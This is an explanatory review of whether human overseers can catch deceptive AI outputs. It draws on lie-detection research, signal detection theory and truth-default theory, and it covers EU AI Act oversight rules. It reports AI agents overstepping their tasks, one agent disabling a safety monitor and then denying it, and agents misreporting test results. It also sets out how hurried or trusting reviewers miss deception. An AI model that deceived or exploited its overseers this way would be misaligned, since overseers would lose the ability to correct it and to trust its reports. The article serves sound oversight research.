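# Can human overseers catch AI deception when urgency and emotion are manipulated?

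## What is a human overseer asked to do, and what counts as deception by an AI?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means people check what an AI system writes or does, and can reject or correct it. Hospitals, universities and software companies use it as a safeguard, and European Union law will soon require it for some systems. It works only if the person notices when something is wrong, which is hardest when the output itself is misleading. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text that can convey urgency or emotion as well as facts. A reviewer who feels hurried, frightened or guilty may check less well than a calm one. Evidence on how much these feelings affect checking comes from the psychology of lying, research on stress and fraud, and recent experiments with people who work alongside AI.

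*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity. An organisation must assign someone, called the overseer or reviewer, to monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. Oversight succeeds to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

### Three places where people check AI

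Some checking happens before a model is released to the public. Raters compare a model's answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters prefer a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth, training strengthens whatever produced the falsehood. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) are sceptical of many reports of scheming AI, but they accept that systems trained this way can pursue a badly specified goal in ways nobody wanted.

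An AI agent carries out a job in many steps, using tools such as a file system or an email account, and needs checking while it works. Its overseer may have to approve particular steps beforehand or read the agent's report of them afterwards, and that report can be false. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a safety monitor during a routine task and then told its user that it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company said this might be "benign" over-persistence, and that it had no satisfying explanation.

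*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, some from tests and some from real use, in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them the agent both overstepped its task and showed some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. An overseer who reads the logs therefore has a better chance of catching deception than one who reads only the agent's summary. The catalogue relies mostly on public reporting, and its compilers say they cannot rule out much more severe incidents.

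In other settings, the AI system only advises and a person decides. Gaube and colleagues describe a tool that checks head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews the flags and decides what to do, and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. The urgency here is real, and a reviewer who treated every call to act quickly as a warning sign would harm patients.

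A large workload also creates haste. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about fifteen seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Faas and colleagues also adopt four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over one's own conduct (which a tired or drunk reviewer lacks), and the will to do the job properly. Urgency and emotion plausibly weaken an overseer's self-control and limit their knowledge by cutting short the search for it.

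### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written the overseer's role into its general statute on AI, the AI Act. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include certain uses in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the companies that provide such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to

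- understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to spot anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

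None of this is binding yet. The high-risk rules were due to cover stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but a week before that date an amending law postponed them. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates.

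Article 14 does not use the word "deception". Overseers under it watch for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which would cover a deceptive output only if somebody recognised it as an anomaly. The clause on automation bias is also modest, because it concerns awareness, and an overseer can know about the bias and still show it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that providers have to enable this awareness, and that the Act divides responsibility for reducing the bias unevenly between providers and the organisations that use their systems.

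### Deception, persuasion and manipulation

Deception between people means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. Requiring intent excludes honest mistakes. Philosophers have disputed every part of this definition, and *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) reviews the debate. Some philosophers also want to include omission, where one person lets another go on believing something false. Omission matters a good deal in oversight because an agent can mislead its overseer without stating anything false, for example by reporting the tests a program passed and leaving out those it failed.

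*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses "persuasion" for any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist. This includes both rational persuasion, which supplies facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) base their experiments at Google DeepMind on the same categories. Both papers treat deception as manipulation that plants a false belief. Much manipulation does not involve deception, since a writer can exploit a reader's guilt without stating anything untrue.

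Emotional framing is wording that changes how a message makes the reader feel without changing its factual content. For example, an AI can report three failed tests in a flat list or in an alarming paragraph. Such framing is not always manipulative. *A Mechanism-Based Approach* acknowledges that sound reasoning takes relevant feelings into account, and readers should be alarmed by an alarming fact. Framing becomes manipulative when the feeling replaces the evidence.

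False urgency is a claim that someone must decide quickly when they don't have to. Akbulut and colleagues list it among eight manipulative cues, along with appeals to fear and to guilt. Because the claim is factual, an overseer can check it by finding out who set the deadline and what happens if it passes. But checking takes time, which the overseer has been told they don't have.

### Can an AI intend to deceive?

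Definitions of AI deception differ on whether it must be deliberate. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology, in which a language model deceives when it deliberately conceals or fabricates information to create a belief that the model itself considers false. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) leaves out that requirement and defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A system can do that whether or not it literally has beliefs or goals.

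*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises a definition of deception by Ward and colleagues that keeps intent but ties it to behaviour. Suppose an agent reports that a program passed all its tests when it failed some. The test for intent is to imagine that the overseer would have believed the program passed whatever the agent wrote. If a truthful report would then have suited the agent equally well, the agent made the false report to create the false belief, and so intended to create it.

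Such a test is hard to run on a real model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows a scale of deception from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads by its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Many cases are hard to place between instinct and deliberate bluffing. A dog that whines to go out and then plays in the garden may be planning to mislead its owner or only following a habit. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the better guess. Language models are harder still to classify, because a model in a fictional scenario may only be playing a deceptive character.

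Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, think researchers have been too quick to see plans in what AI systems do. They compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Enthusiasts interpreted chimpanzees' signs as sentences until the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed recordings of his own chimp, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues take the danger of AI deception seriously, but they want control conditions and less language that attributes mental states to AI.

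Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that outputs can look deceptive without a deceptive mechanism. The paper's example is a program that uses one coin toss to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time the program trades and denies it, yet nothing in it aims to influence anyone's beliefs. Better evidence of deceit would be a bias towards useful falsehoods, such as denying trades it made but not confessing to trades it never made. In Shkolnikov's experiments on two families of openly available models, some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without any deceptive mechanism, while other tests showed that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for misleading. Shkolnikov argues that even this effect would not show that the model came up with the strategy independently.

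An AI's intent mostly makes little difference to the reviewer's job. The coin-tossing program's denial misleads a manager as much as a deliberate one would. Either way, the reviewer has to check the statement against independent evidence and reject the work if the two disagree. So when an AI's intent is in dispute, it makes sense to use Park and colleagues' definition and call its behaviour deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of a goal. That definition excludes one-off errors, but the reviewer still has to catch them.

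An AI's intent matters more to whoever designs the review, because a habit continues unchanged when the checks change, whereas a system that responds to what its reviewer believes might adapt to them. Such a system might also learn that a hurried or upset reviewer is easier to deceive.

### Prompted and unprompted detection

Most laboratory studies of lie detection test prompted detection, in which the experimenter tells participants that some of the messages are lies and asks them which ones. Unprompted detection means noticing deception during ordinary work, without being told to look for it. Most overseers are doing unprompted detection, or something between the two. The experts in the grading workshops, for example, knew they were looking for mistakes, but nobody had suggested that the AI system might mislead them.

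Results from the two kinds of study differ greatly. People asked to judge whether a message is honest do slightly better than chance, while people who aren't asked may never consider it. Prompted studies therefore measure how well people judge honesty when asked, but not how often a reviewer at work would think to question it unprompted.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Percentage correct is a poor measure of a reviewer. If 99 reports in 100 are honest, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time but catches none of the dishonest ones. Signal detection theory separately measures how well a reviewer can tell dishonest reports from honest ones and how readily the reviewer flags a report as dishonest, which a single percentage combines.

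Take "deceptive" as the signal. The hit rate is the share of deceptive messages that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest messages that she flags. The theory supposes that every message strikes her as more or less suspicious, that deceptive ones do so more strongly on average, and that she flags whatever passes a threshold. If the impressions from honest and from deceptive messages form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their peaks is her sensitivity:

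d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The position of her threshold, measured from the midpoint between the peaks, is her criterion:

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5. A d' of zero means she cannot tell the two kinds of message apart. A positive c means she needs a lot of evidence before she calls something deceptive, and a negative c means she needs little.

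A hypothetical reviewer reads 100 deceptive and 100 honest reports from an agent, first in calm conditions and then under pressure. The table gives three invented ways the pressure could affect her.

| Condition | Deceptive reports flagged | Honest reports flagged | Correct overall | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 69 | 31 | 69% | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Sensitivity falls | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
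| Criterion rises | 50 | 16 | 67% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Both | 40 | 22 | 59% | 0.52 | 0.51 |

A false deadline might lower the reviewer's sensitivity, because she no longer has time to compare the report with the logs. It might instead raise her criterion, because delaying the work now seems more harmful. Her overall score would then fall only from 69% to 67%, but she would miss 50 deceptive reports instead of 31. Fear might lower her criterion, so that she flags nearly everything.

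If a reviewer's criterion has risen, she can still tell honest reports from deceptive ones, and a warning or a rule that every doubtful case gets a second look may be enough to lower it again. If her sensitivity has fallen, she needs more time or better evidence. A warning does little in that case, because at a d' of 0.51 she could catch 69 deceptive reports again only by flagging about 50 of the 100 honest ones.

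When the base rate (the share of all messages that are deceptive) is low, extra suspicion produces even more false alarms for each deceptive message caught. If only 10 reports in 1,000 are deceptive, the calm reviewer in the table flags about 7 of them and about 307 honest ones, so roughly one flag in 45 is right. Anyone in that job has a sensible reason to raise the threshold for flagging, even if no AI system is pressuring them.

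## How accurately do people tell lies from truths under calm conditions?

When nothing is rushing or upsetting them, people who know that some messages are lies correctly classify about 54% of the messages as lies or truths, compared with 50% for guessing. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) reports this figure from a meta-analysis that combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges.

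In most of the experiments, researchers record volunteers telling truths and lies, then play the recordings to other volunteers, who decide which statements are lies. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 messages, usually on video with sound, and a typical message lasted 52 seconds. In most studies, exactly half the messages were lies. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges knew the speakers, had special training or could use an aid such as a polygraph, so their figure describes untrained strangers deciding on the spot.

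Judges correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tend to believe what they hear. Given 100 of each, the average judge would miss 53 lies and mistake 39 truths for lies.

Accuracy varies little between studies. Across 292 groups of judges, average accuracy ranged from 31% to 73%, but fewer than one in seven groups scored above 60%. The extreme scores came from studies with few judgements, and Bond and DePaulo think the high ones were most likely due to chance.

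### Sensitivity and criterion in the pooled data

With lies as the signal, the pooled hit rate is 0.47 and the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39, so

d' = z(0.47) − z(0.39) ≈ −0.08 + 0.28 = 0.20

c = −[z(0.47) + z(0.39)] / 2 ≈ −[−0.08 − 0.28] / 2 = 0.18

With a d' of 0.20, the bell curves for lies and truths overlap almost completely. The invented calm reviewer in the previous section had a d' of 0.99, about five times as high. The c is positive because the judges tended to believe what they were told.

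These values are approximate because they come from rates averaged over many studies whose judges had different thresholds. Bond and DePaulo also calculated d' separately for 207 groups of judges and got a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.22, so the approximation is close.

They also report an effect size of about 0.40, which is the difference between how truthful the truths seemed and how truthful the lies seemed, divided by the spread among judges. If every judge in a study scored between 53% and 55%, the effect size could be very large because everyone beat chance by a similar margin, yet each judge would still misclassify almost half the messages. An effect of 0.40 is respectable for social psychology, and it shows that the small advantage over guessing is real, but d' is a better guide to how many lies a reviewer would catch.

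### Gifted judges and professionals

Bond and DePaulo's second meta-analysis (2008) found that judges barely differ in their ability to spot lies, so an organisation may struggle to find reviewers with a talent for it. Senders, the people telling the lies or truths, differ about seven times as much, according to the summary by Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021). Whether a lie gets caught therefore depends far more on the person telling it than on the judge. Judges repeatedly misjudge honest people who look shifty and liars who look sincere. Levine, Daiku and Masip also cite a review which found that age, education, cognitive ability and personality do not predict a judge's accuracy.

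Professional experience does not seem to help either. Bond and DePaulo found 20 comparisons in which non-experts judged the same messages as experts such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. The non-experts did very slightly better, by a margin that chance could easily produce. Across the whole literature, experts averaged less than 55% accuracy. They were also a little more suspicious than other people, accepting 52% of messages as true compared with 56%.

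Auditors in these experiments see only a short clip, without the accounts they would have at work. The comparison shows that professionals are no better than other people at reading a stranger's manner and words, but it doesn't measure how well they use evidence.

### Wrong cues or weak cues?

Psychologists have suggested that judges may score this poorly because they look for the wrong signs, such as a shifty gaze, or because lies leave few signs to find. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested both explanations with a "lens model". The psychologist Egon Brunswik devised this method to study how people infer something they cannot see from cues they can, as a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. For lies, it compares how strongly each cue correlates with actual lying and with being judged a liar.

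Surveys seem to support the wrong-cue explanation, but people's judgements do not closely follow their stated beliefs. In 51 of 58 countries, people most often said that liars avoid eye contact, which has almost no connection with lying. Hartwig and Bond gathered correlations between cues and judgements from 153 groups of speakers and compared them with an earlier meta-analysis of real signs of lying. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

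| Cue | Correlation with being judged deceptive | Correlation with actually lying |
|---|---|---|
| Seems competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| Gives a plausible account | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Sounds uncertain | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Gives many details | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Seems nervous | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Looks away | 0.28 | 0.05 |

In practice, judges pay less attention to gaze than to plausibility and detail, which are somewhat related to lying. Across 57 cues, those that swayed judges most also tended to be the better signs of lying (a correlation of 0.59), and Hartwig and Bond found no cue that judges reliably interpreted in the wrong direction. Judges go wrong mainly by giving each cue too much weight. In absolute size, the cues' correlations averaged 0.25 with judgements but only 0.09 with lying. The gap is largest for how competent the speaker seems, although that cue's correlation with lying is based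 on three small groups of speakers.

Hartwig and Bond then considered the cues in combination. They measured accuracy as the correlation between what judges decided and what was true, and split it into three factors:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The 0.36 measures how well the cues together predict who is lying, and the 0.63 measures how well they predict whom judges will call a liar. The 0.93 measures how closely those two predictions agree, and it would be low if judges relied on the wrong cues. Raising it to 1 would lift accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. In other fields where researchers have used the lens model, cues predict the truth much better, averaging 0.80. If cues predicted lies that well, accuracy would reach 0.47 without any improvement in the judges.

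The 0.93 is less certain than it looks because Hartwig and Bond could not measure it directly. They divided 0.21 by the other two factors, which assumes that the errors in the two predictions are unrelated. When they borrowed an estimate of that relation from other fields, the figure fell to between 0.73 and 0.86. Even at 0.73, perfect use of the cues would raise accuracy only to about 0.27. The second explanation, that good cues hardly exist, therefore fits the data better. Telling judges what to look for can't achieve much if that is true, and Hartwig and Bond recommend finding ways to make liars show more cues.

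### Objections to the laboratory evidence

*Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) found that statistical formulas combining several cues predicted lying about equally well whether liars were highly motivated or had no special reason to succeed. Across 26,866 messages, the correlation was 0.55 for the highly motivated liars, most of whom were covering up real crimes, and 0.54 for the others. Strong emotion made no significant difference either. These results weigh against a common criticism that the lies in this research are too trivial, because a student who lies at an experimenter's request has little to lose, while fear or guilt might give away a guilty suspect. However, only 16 of the 144 groups of speakers were highly motivated, so the analysis could have missed a small effect.

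One possible reason is that honest people also fear being disbelieved. An innocent suspect may look as frightened as a guilty one, in which case the interviewer can't use fear to tell them apart. Bond and DePaulo likewise found that people with a motive to be believed look more deceptive whether or not they are lying. When experimenters varied the motive directly, judges were only slightly better at telling motivated lies from truths.

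The judge's own stakes may matter too. In *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) argue that people detect lies accurately when missing one would be dangerous, or when they need not worry about the social consequences of accusing someone. Both conditions could apply to an overseer, who may be guarding against serious harm and has little reason to feel awkward about doubting a computer program. But part of their case concerns unconscious reactions in the brain and body, which would help an overseer only if they changed her decision.

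Another objection is that experiments use too few liars. A typical experiment has only 16 senders, and a few unusually transparent ones could distort the result. Levine and colleagues examined this with data from 50 people who each answered eight questions, four of them falsely, and then judged one another, producing 19,348 usable judgements. Judges' accuracy had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3 percentage points, compared with 8 for senders. The researchers drew thousands of simulated experiments from these data and showed that studies with few judgements give unstable results and that studies with few senders risk unrepeatable ones. This is a good reason to distrust a small study that reports an exceptional score. It is a weaker objection to the 54% average, because large studies cluster around that figure.

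Differences between senders create a particular problem for AI oversight. If a company uses a single model, all its reviewers are in effect judging one sender. An average over thousands of human senders can't show whether it is unusually easy or hard to tell when that model is lying.

The objection that matters most for oversight, which Bond and DePaulo raise themselves, is that their judges had to decide at once, knew little about the speaker's motives and could not look anything up. When people describe how they discovered a lie in everyday life, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time and usually cite physical evidence or what somebody else told them. The discovery often took days, weeks or months. We can therefore infer little from the 54% figure about how well people detect lies when they can investigate.

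### Methods that reach about 70%

Hartwig and Bond estimate that formulas combining several cues would correctly classify about 68% of new lies and truths. To build such a formula, researchers need many statements from similar situations that they already know to be lies or truths. They score the cues in each statement and find the combination that best separates the two. A person judging a single unfamiliar statement has no such data, which helps to explain why unaided judges do so much worse.

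Other methods, which look only at the content of what someone says, sometimes average around 70% accuracy, according to research cited in *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026). Two of the best established, Criteria-Based Content Analysis and Reality Monitoring, use checklists of features such as details of time and place, reported conversation and a coherent story. Both are based on the idea that people describe real experiences differently from invented ones. They therefore require a reasonably full account of a supposed personal experience and someone to go through it systematically.

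Bogaard and colleagues gave 246 people eight accounts of bad experiences, such as an accident or a crime, half of them invented. Some participants watched a video, some heard only the audio and some read a transcript. The readers were right about 59% of the truths and 39% of the lies, an average of 49%, which is no better than guessing. The other two groups did about the same. Participants who knew more about which verbal features help distinguish truths from lies rated true accounts as slightly more credible, but were no better at recognising false ones.

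Interviewers can also draw out contradictions by choosing when to reveal their evidence. Hartwig and Bond describe an experiment in which every participant touched a briefcase and some stole a wallet from it. When the interviewer began by saying that their fingerprints were on the briefcase, thieves and innocent participants both gave plausible explanations. When the interviewer instead asked whether they had seen or touched a briefcase, without mentioning the fingerprints, the thieves often denied having been near it. This works only if the interviewer has evidence that the speaker doesn't know about.

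### From human liars to AI systems

Reviewers can't see or hear an AI agent when they read its report, but this probably makes them little worse at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo found that people judging from transcripts did about as well as people who watched video with sound, and better than people who watched silent video.

The cues that remain in AI-written text may be even weaker than those in human lies. Someone inventing a story may hesitate, contradict themselves or run short of detail. A language model need not show nervousness, and it can supply times, places and quotations for something that never happened. The checklist methods lose their rationale because a model has no memory of living through the event. Fluent AI text also tends to seem competent, plausible and detailed, qualities that make human speakers more believable. A reviewer who relies on the wording alone could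 therefore be less than 54% accurate, but these studies all used human senders, so they cannot establish that.

Familiarity might help overseers, who may read the same model's output every day. In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges who had already seen a sender averaged 56% accuracy, compared with 52% for those who had not. Developers can also collect thousands of outputs from one model in similar situations, which is the kind of material needed for statistical formulas. This is one reason to consider automated detectors, although developers would still have to establish which outputs were deceptive.

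Research on deepfakes, AI-generated media made to look real, offers a partial parallel. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers covering 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.5%. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for sampling error, ran from 48.9% to 62.1%, so the result doesn't rule out guessing. Accuracy for text was 52.0% (37.4% to 65.9%). Training with feedback, help from AI and exaggerating a fake's visible flaws raised accuracy to about 65%, especially for video. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found 56.1% accuracy for still images of faces across 36 studies, which was better than chance.

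These percentages are close to the 54% for lies, but they measure a different task. Participants had to decide whether a person or a machine had produced something, whereas an overseer already knows that the AI wrote the report and needs to judge whether it is true. Deepfake results also vary more between studies than lie detection results do. Somoray, Miller and Holmes found in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* that performance depends partly on the quality of the fake and on familiarity with its subject. Diel and colleagues searched for studies only up to October 2024, so their figures predate today's models.

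An overseer has a large advantage over the judges in lie detection experiments because she can check many of an AI's claims. If an agent reports that a program passed its tests, she can run the tests again or open the log. She can also question the agent about its work before telling it what the log contains, much as the interviewer did with the fingerprints. The 54% figure is a rough guide to how accurate she would be if she judged only by how the report reads. Her ability to tell lies from truths would then be so low that pressure could reduce it only slightly. A false deadline could do more harm if it stopped her from opening a log she would otherwise have checked.

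## Why do people believe by default, and what makes them start to doubt?

Most people believe most of what they hear, and it usually doesn't occur to them that they might be hearing a lie. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, calls this the truth-default. His theory describes what makes people leave this default and what they do next. It matters for oversight because a reviewer who never wonders whether an AI's report is false has little reason to check the AI's logs.

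Levine set out the whole theory in a 2014 article. Targow (2020) attached the article to *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief*, in a murder appeal before the Supreme Court of California. He argued that the jurors had no context in which to doubt a key witness, because they had heard her denials before the judge let the defence make its opening statement. His argument relied on Levine's central claim that people need a prompt before they start to doubt.

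### From belief to suspicion and back

Levine distinguishes the truth-default from truth bias. Truth bias is the tendency to believe messages whether or not they are honest, measured as the share of messages people believe. People can show this bias even while considering whether each message is a lie, as the judges in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis did. In the truth-default state, people don't consider whether they are being lied to.

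Levine's 2014 article summarises the most direct evidence for the truth-default, an experiment by his colleague David Clare. Participants heard true and false statements, some plausible and some not, either face to face or on video. Of the participants who wrote down their thoughts before being asked about honesty, fewer than 5% mentioned honesty or deception. Those who were asked about honesty first mentioned it far more often. People may not write down a faint doubt, so the share who had doubts could be higher than 5%.

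*Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) describes how psychology researchers often have an assistant pose as another participant in a laboratory study. The real participants almost never suspect it. Their accuracy at detecting this lie is close to zero, far below the 54% accuracy of people who know they are judging lies.

A trigger is an event or piece of information that makes someone start to suspect deception. Levine lists five, and says that there are others:

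- the speaker seems to have a motive to deceive;
- the speaker's manner seems dishonest;
- the message contradicts itself;
- the message conflicts with something the listener knows;
- somebody else warns the listener.

People are much more likely to doubt a statement when they see a motive to lie. In three experiments, Levine and two colleagues found that people believed almost every confession of wrongdoing but often doubted denials, since a guilty person has an obvious reason to deny it. Users may be less likely to doubt an AI agent for this reason, because many wouldn't think a program has anything to gain.

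A weak trigger may have no effect. A strong one, or several together, takes the listener across a threshold into suspicion, where she suspends belief, examines the message and looks for evidence. She needs more evidence to cross the higher threshold for concluding that the message is deceptive. If she finds evidence that clears the speaker, she actively judges the message honest. If she finds little either way, she may remain suspicious for a time, but Levine thinks she eventually returns to believing by default.

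Suppose an agent reports that a program passed all its tests, but the reviewer remembers that one of them was failing that morning. This makes her suspicious, so she opens the log. If it shows a failure, she rejects the work. If finding the right entry would take twenty minutes and she thinks she has five, she may give up and approve the work. By the next report, her doubt may have gone, even though she never found out whether the first report was true.

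The signal detection measures d' and c are calculated as if the reviewer assessed every message, so they leave out the threshold for suspicion. Suppose a reviewer would catch 47% of deceptive reports if she assessed them all, but only one report in twenty makes her suspicious enough to assess it. If those reports are no more likely than the rest to be deceptive, she catches about 2% of the deceptive ones. Perfect judgement would raise that only to 5%. A reviewer like this would catch much more deception by doubting more often than by judging more skilfully.

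### Why Levine thinks the default is useful

On his website, in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine recalls that he first saw truth bias, the habit of believing, as flawed or lazy thinking and the immediate cause of poor lie detection. He now thinks this habit usually leads people to correct beliefs. He dropped his original name for the theory, "Truth Bias Theory", partly because "bias" sounds like a fault.

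He mainly argues that communication could not work without a presumption of honesty. In *When to believe lies*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), he imagines a world in which people had to assess the truth of every piece of information they received. Uncertainty would slow them down and make it hard to cooperate. He thinks avoiding this is well worth being deceived occasionally.

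The presumption is also usually right, because lying is fairly rare. In a nationally representative survey of 1,000 people that Levine's 2014 article cites, the most common number of lies told in the previous day was zero, and a few prolific liars told most of the lies. Some evolutionary theorists expect that since humans evolved the ability to lie, they must also have evolved the ability to spot lies, but Levine thinks deterrence is more efficient than detection. Parents teach children not to lie, major religions forbid it and most legal systems punish it, so people can generally believe one another.

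This argument is weaker for AI systems, which didn't grow up under those prohibitions. How often a model misleads users depends on its training and task, and a reviewer can find out only by checking. Levine also qualifies his claim, since he considers trust a great advantage where most communication is honest and being fooled does little harm, but suspicion useful where deception is common or especially damaging. An overseer of a high-risk system may face deception that is rare but very damaging, so Levine's advice gives reasons for both trust and suspicion.

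### The Park-Levine model

In 2001 Levine and Hee Sun Park, another communication researcher, published a formula for how a judge's overall accuracy depends on the base rate:

accuracy = (share honest × accuracy on truths) + (share deceptive × accuracy on lies)

With Bond and DePaulo's figures of 61% for truths and 47% for lies, and equal numbers of each, the result is

(0.50 × 0.61) + (0.50 × 0.47) = 0.54

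If 99% of the messages are honest, it becomes

(0.99 × 0.61) + (0.01 × 0.47) ≈ 0.61

The judge scores higher because more of the messages are now the kind she tends to get right, not because she has become better at telling lies from truths.

Her verdicts are also unreliable, despite the higher score. Suppose she reviews 1,000 AI outputs, 10 of them deceptive, with the same accuracy as before.

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
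|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive outputs | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Honest outputs | 386 | 604 | 990 |
| All outputs | 391 | 609 | 1,000 |

The overseer catches about half the deceptive outputs, but only 1.2% of the outputs she flags are deceptive, compared with 1% of all outputs and 0.9% of those she approves.

When more than about 55% of messages are honest, someone who believes everything is right more often than the average laboratory judge. This supports Levine's view of the default if believing a lie and doubting an honest message do equal harm, but in oversight they often don't. The reviewer in the table wrongly flags about 82 honest outputs for every deceptive one she catches, which would be worthwhile only if missing a deceptive output did more than 82 times as much harm as querying an honest one. A quick, reliable check after each flag might reduce the harm of querying enough to make flagging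 worthwhile.

The formula is true by definition, since overall accuracy is always the weighted average of accuracy on honest messages and accuracy on lies. The model makes a testable prediction only if those two accuracies stay about the same when the share of honest messages changes. Overall accuracy should then rise in a straight line as that share increases. Levine and colleagues had reported results of this kind since 1999. In 2014 Levine, Clare and colleagues, in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, varied the share of lies in three more experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy followed the predicted straight line in all three, with an average correlation of 0.61. It made no difference whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched.

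A judge who leans towards disbelief should show the opposite pattern, and some AI judges do. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to judge recorded interviews with people who might have cheated. It concluded that more than three-quarters of them were lying about cheating. When the share of liars was realistic, its accuracy fell to 15.9%, while humans judge the same interviews with over 70% accuracy. The model is old, but any judge, human or machine, who flags most honest messages will have low accuracy when few people lie.

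The equal split between truths and lies in most experiments therefore affects what the 54% average means. Levine and Serota's *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data, focusing on truth bias, the higher accuracy for truths than for lies (the "veracity effect"), and the consequences of using 50–50 base rates. A company can't predict a reviewer's accuracy at work from her overall score on a balanced test alone. It needs her separate accuracy rates for honest and deceptive outputs, and the share of each among the outputs she reviews at work.

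### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed a stronger default, called "Spinozan" after the philosopher Spinoza. In this account, people cannot understand a claim without first believing it. They can reject it afterwards, but no effort or warning prevents the initial belief. Levine acknowledges a debt to Gilbert but makes the weaker claim that people usually don't consider deception. He leaves open whether they could doubt a claim from the start.

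In *ALIED*, Street (2015) rejects both kinds of default. His Adaptive Lie Detector account distinguishes information about the particular statement, such as a confession, a known motive or the amount of detail, from general knowledge, such as that most people tell the truth or that salespeople often don't. Street argues that people rely on general knowledge when they have few good cues about the statement itself. Since most statements are true, they usually guess "true", which is a sensible response to uncertainty even though it looks like a bias.

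Several findings fit this account. Police officers, who expect people to lie to them, tend to judge statements as lies. People can lean towards disbelief as quickly and easily as towards belief, which is hard to explain if belief always comes first. When Street and a colleague allowed participants to answer "unsure", truth bias shrank, as it should if some "true" answers had been guesses. In a study by Charles Bond and others, the speaker's incentives always revealed whether they were lying, and people who knew only those incentives judged almost perfectly. Accuracy fell to just under 80% when people could also see how the speaker behaved. Street concedes that his account doesn't explain how people choose between two such cues.

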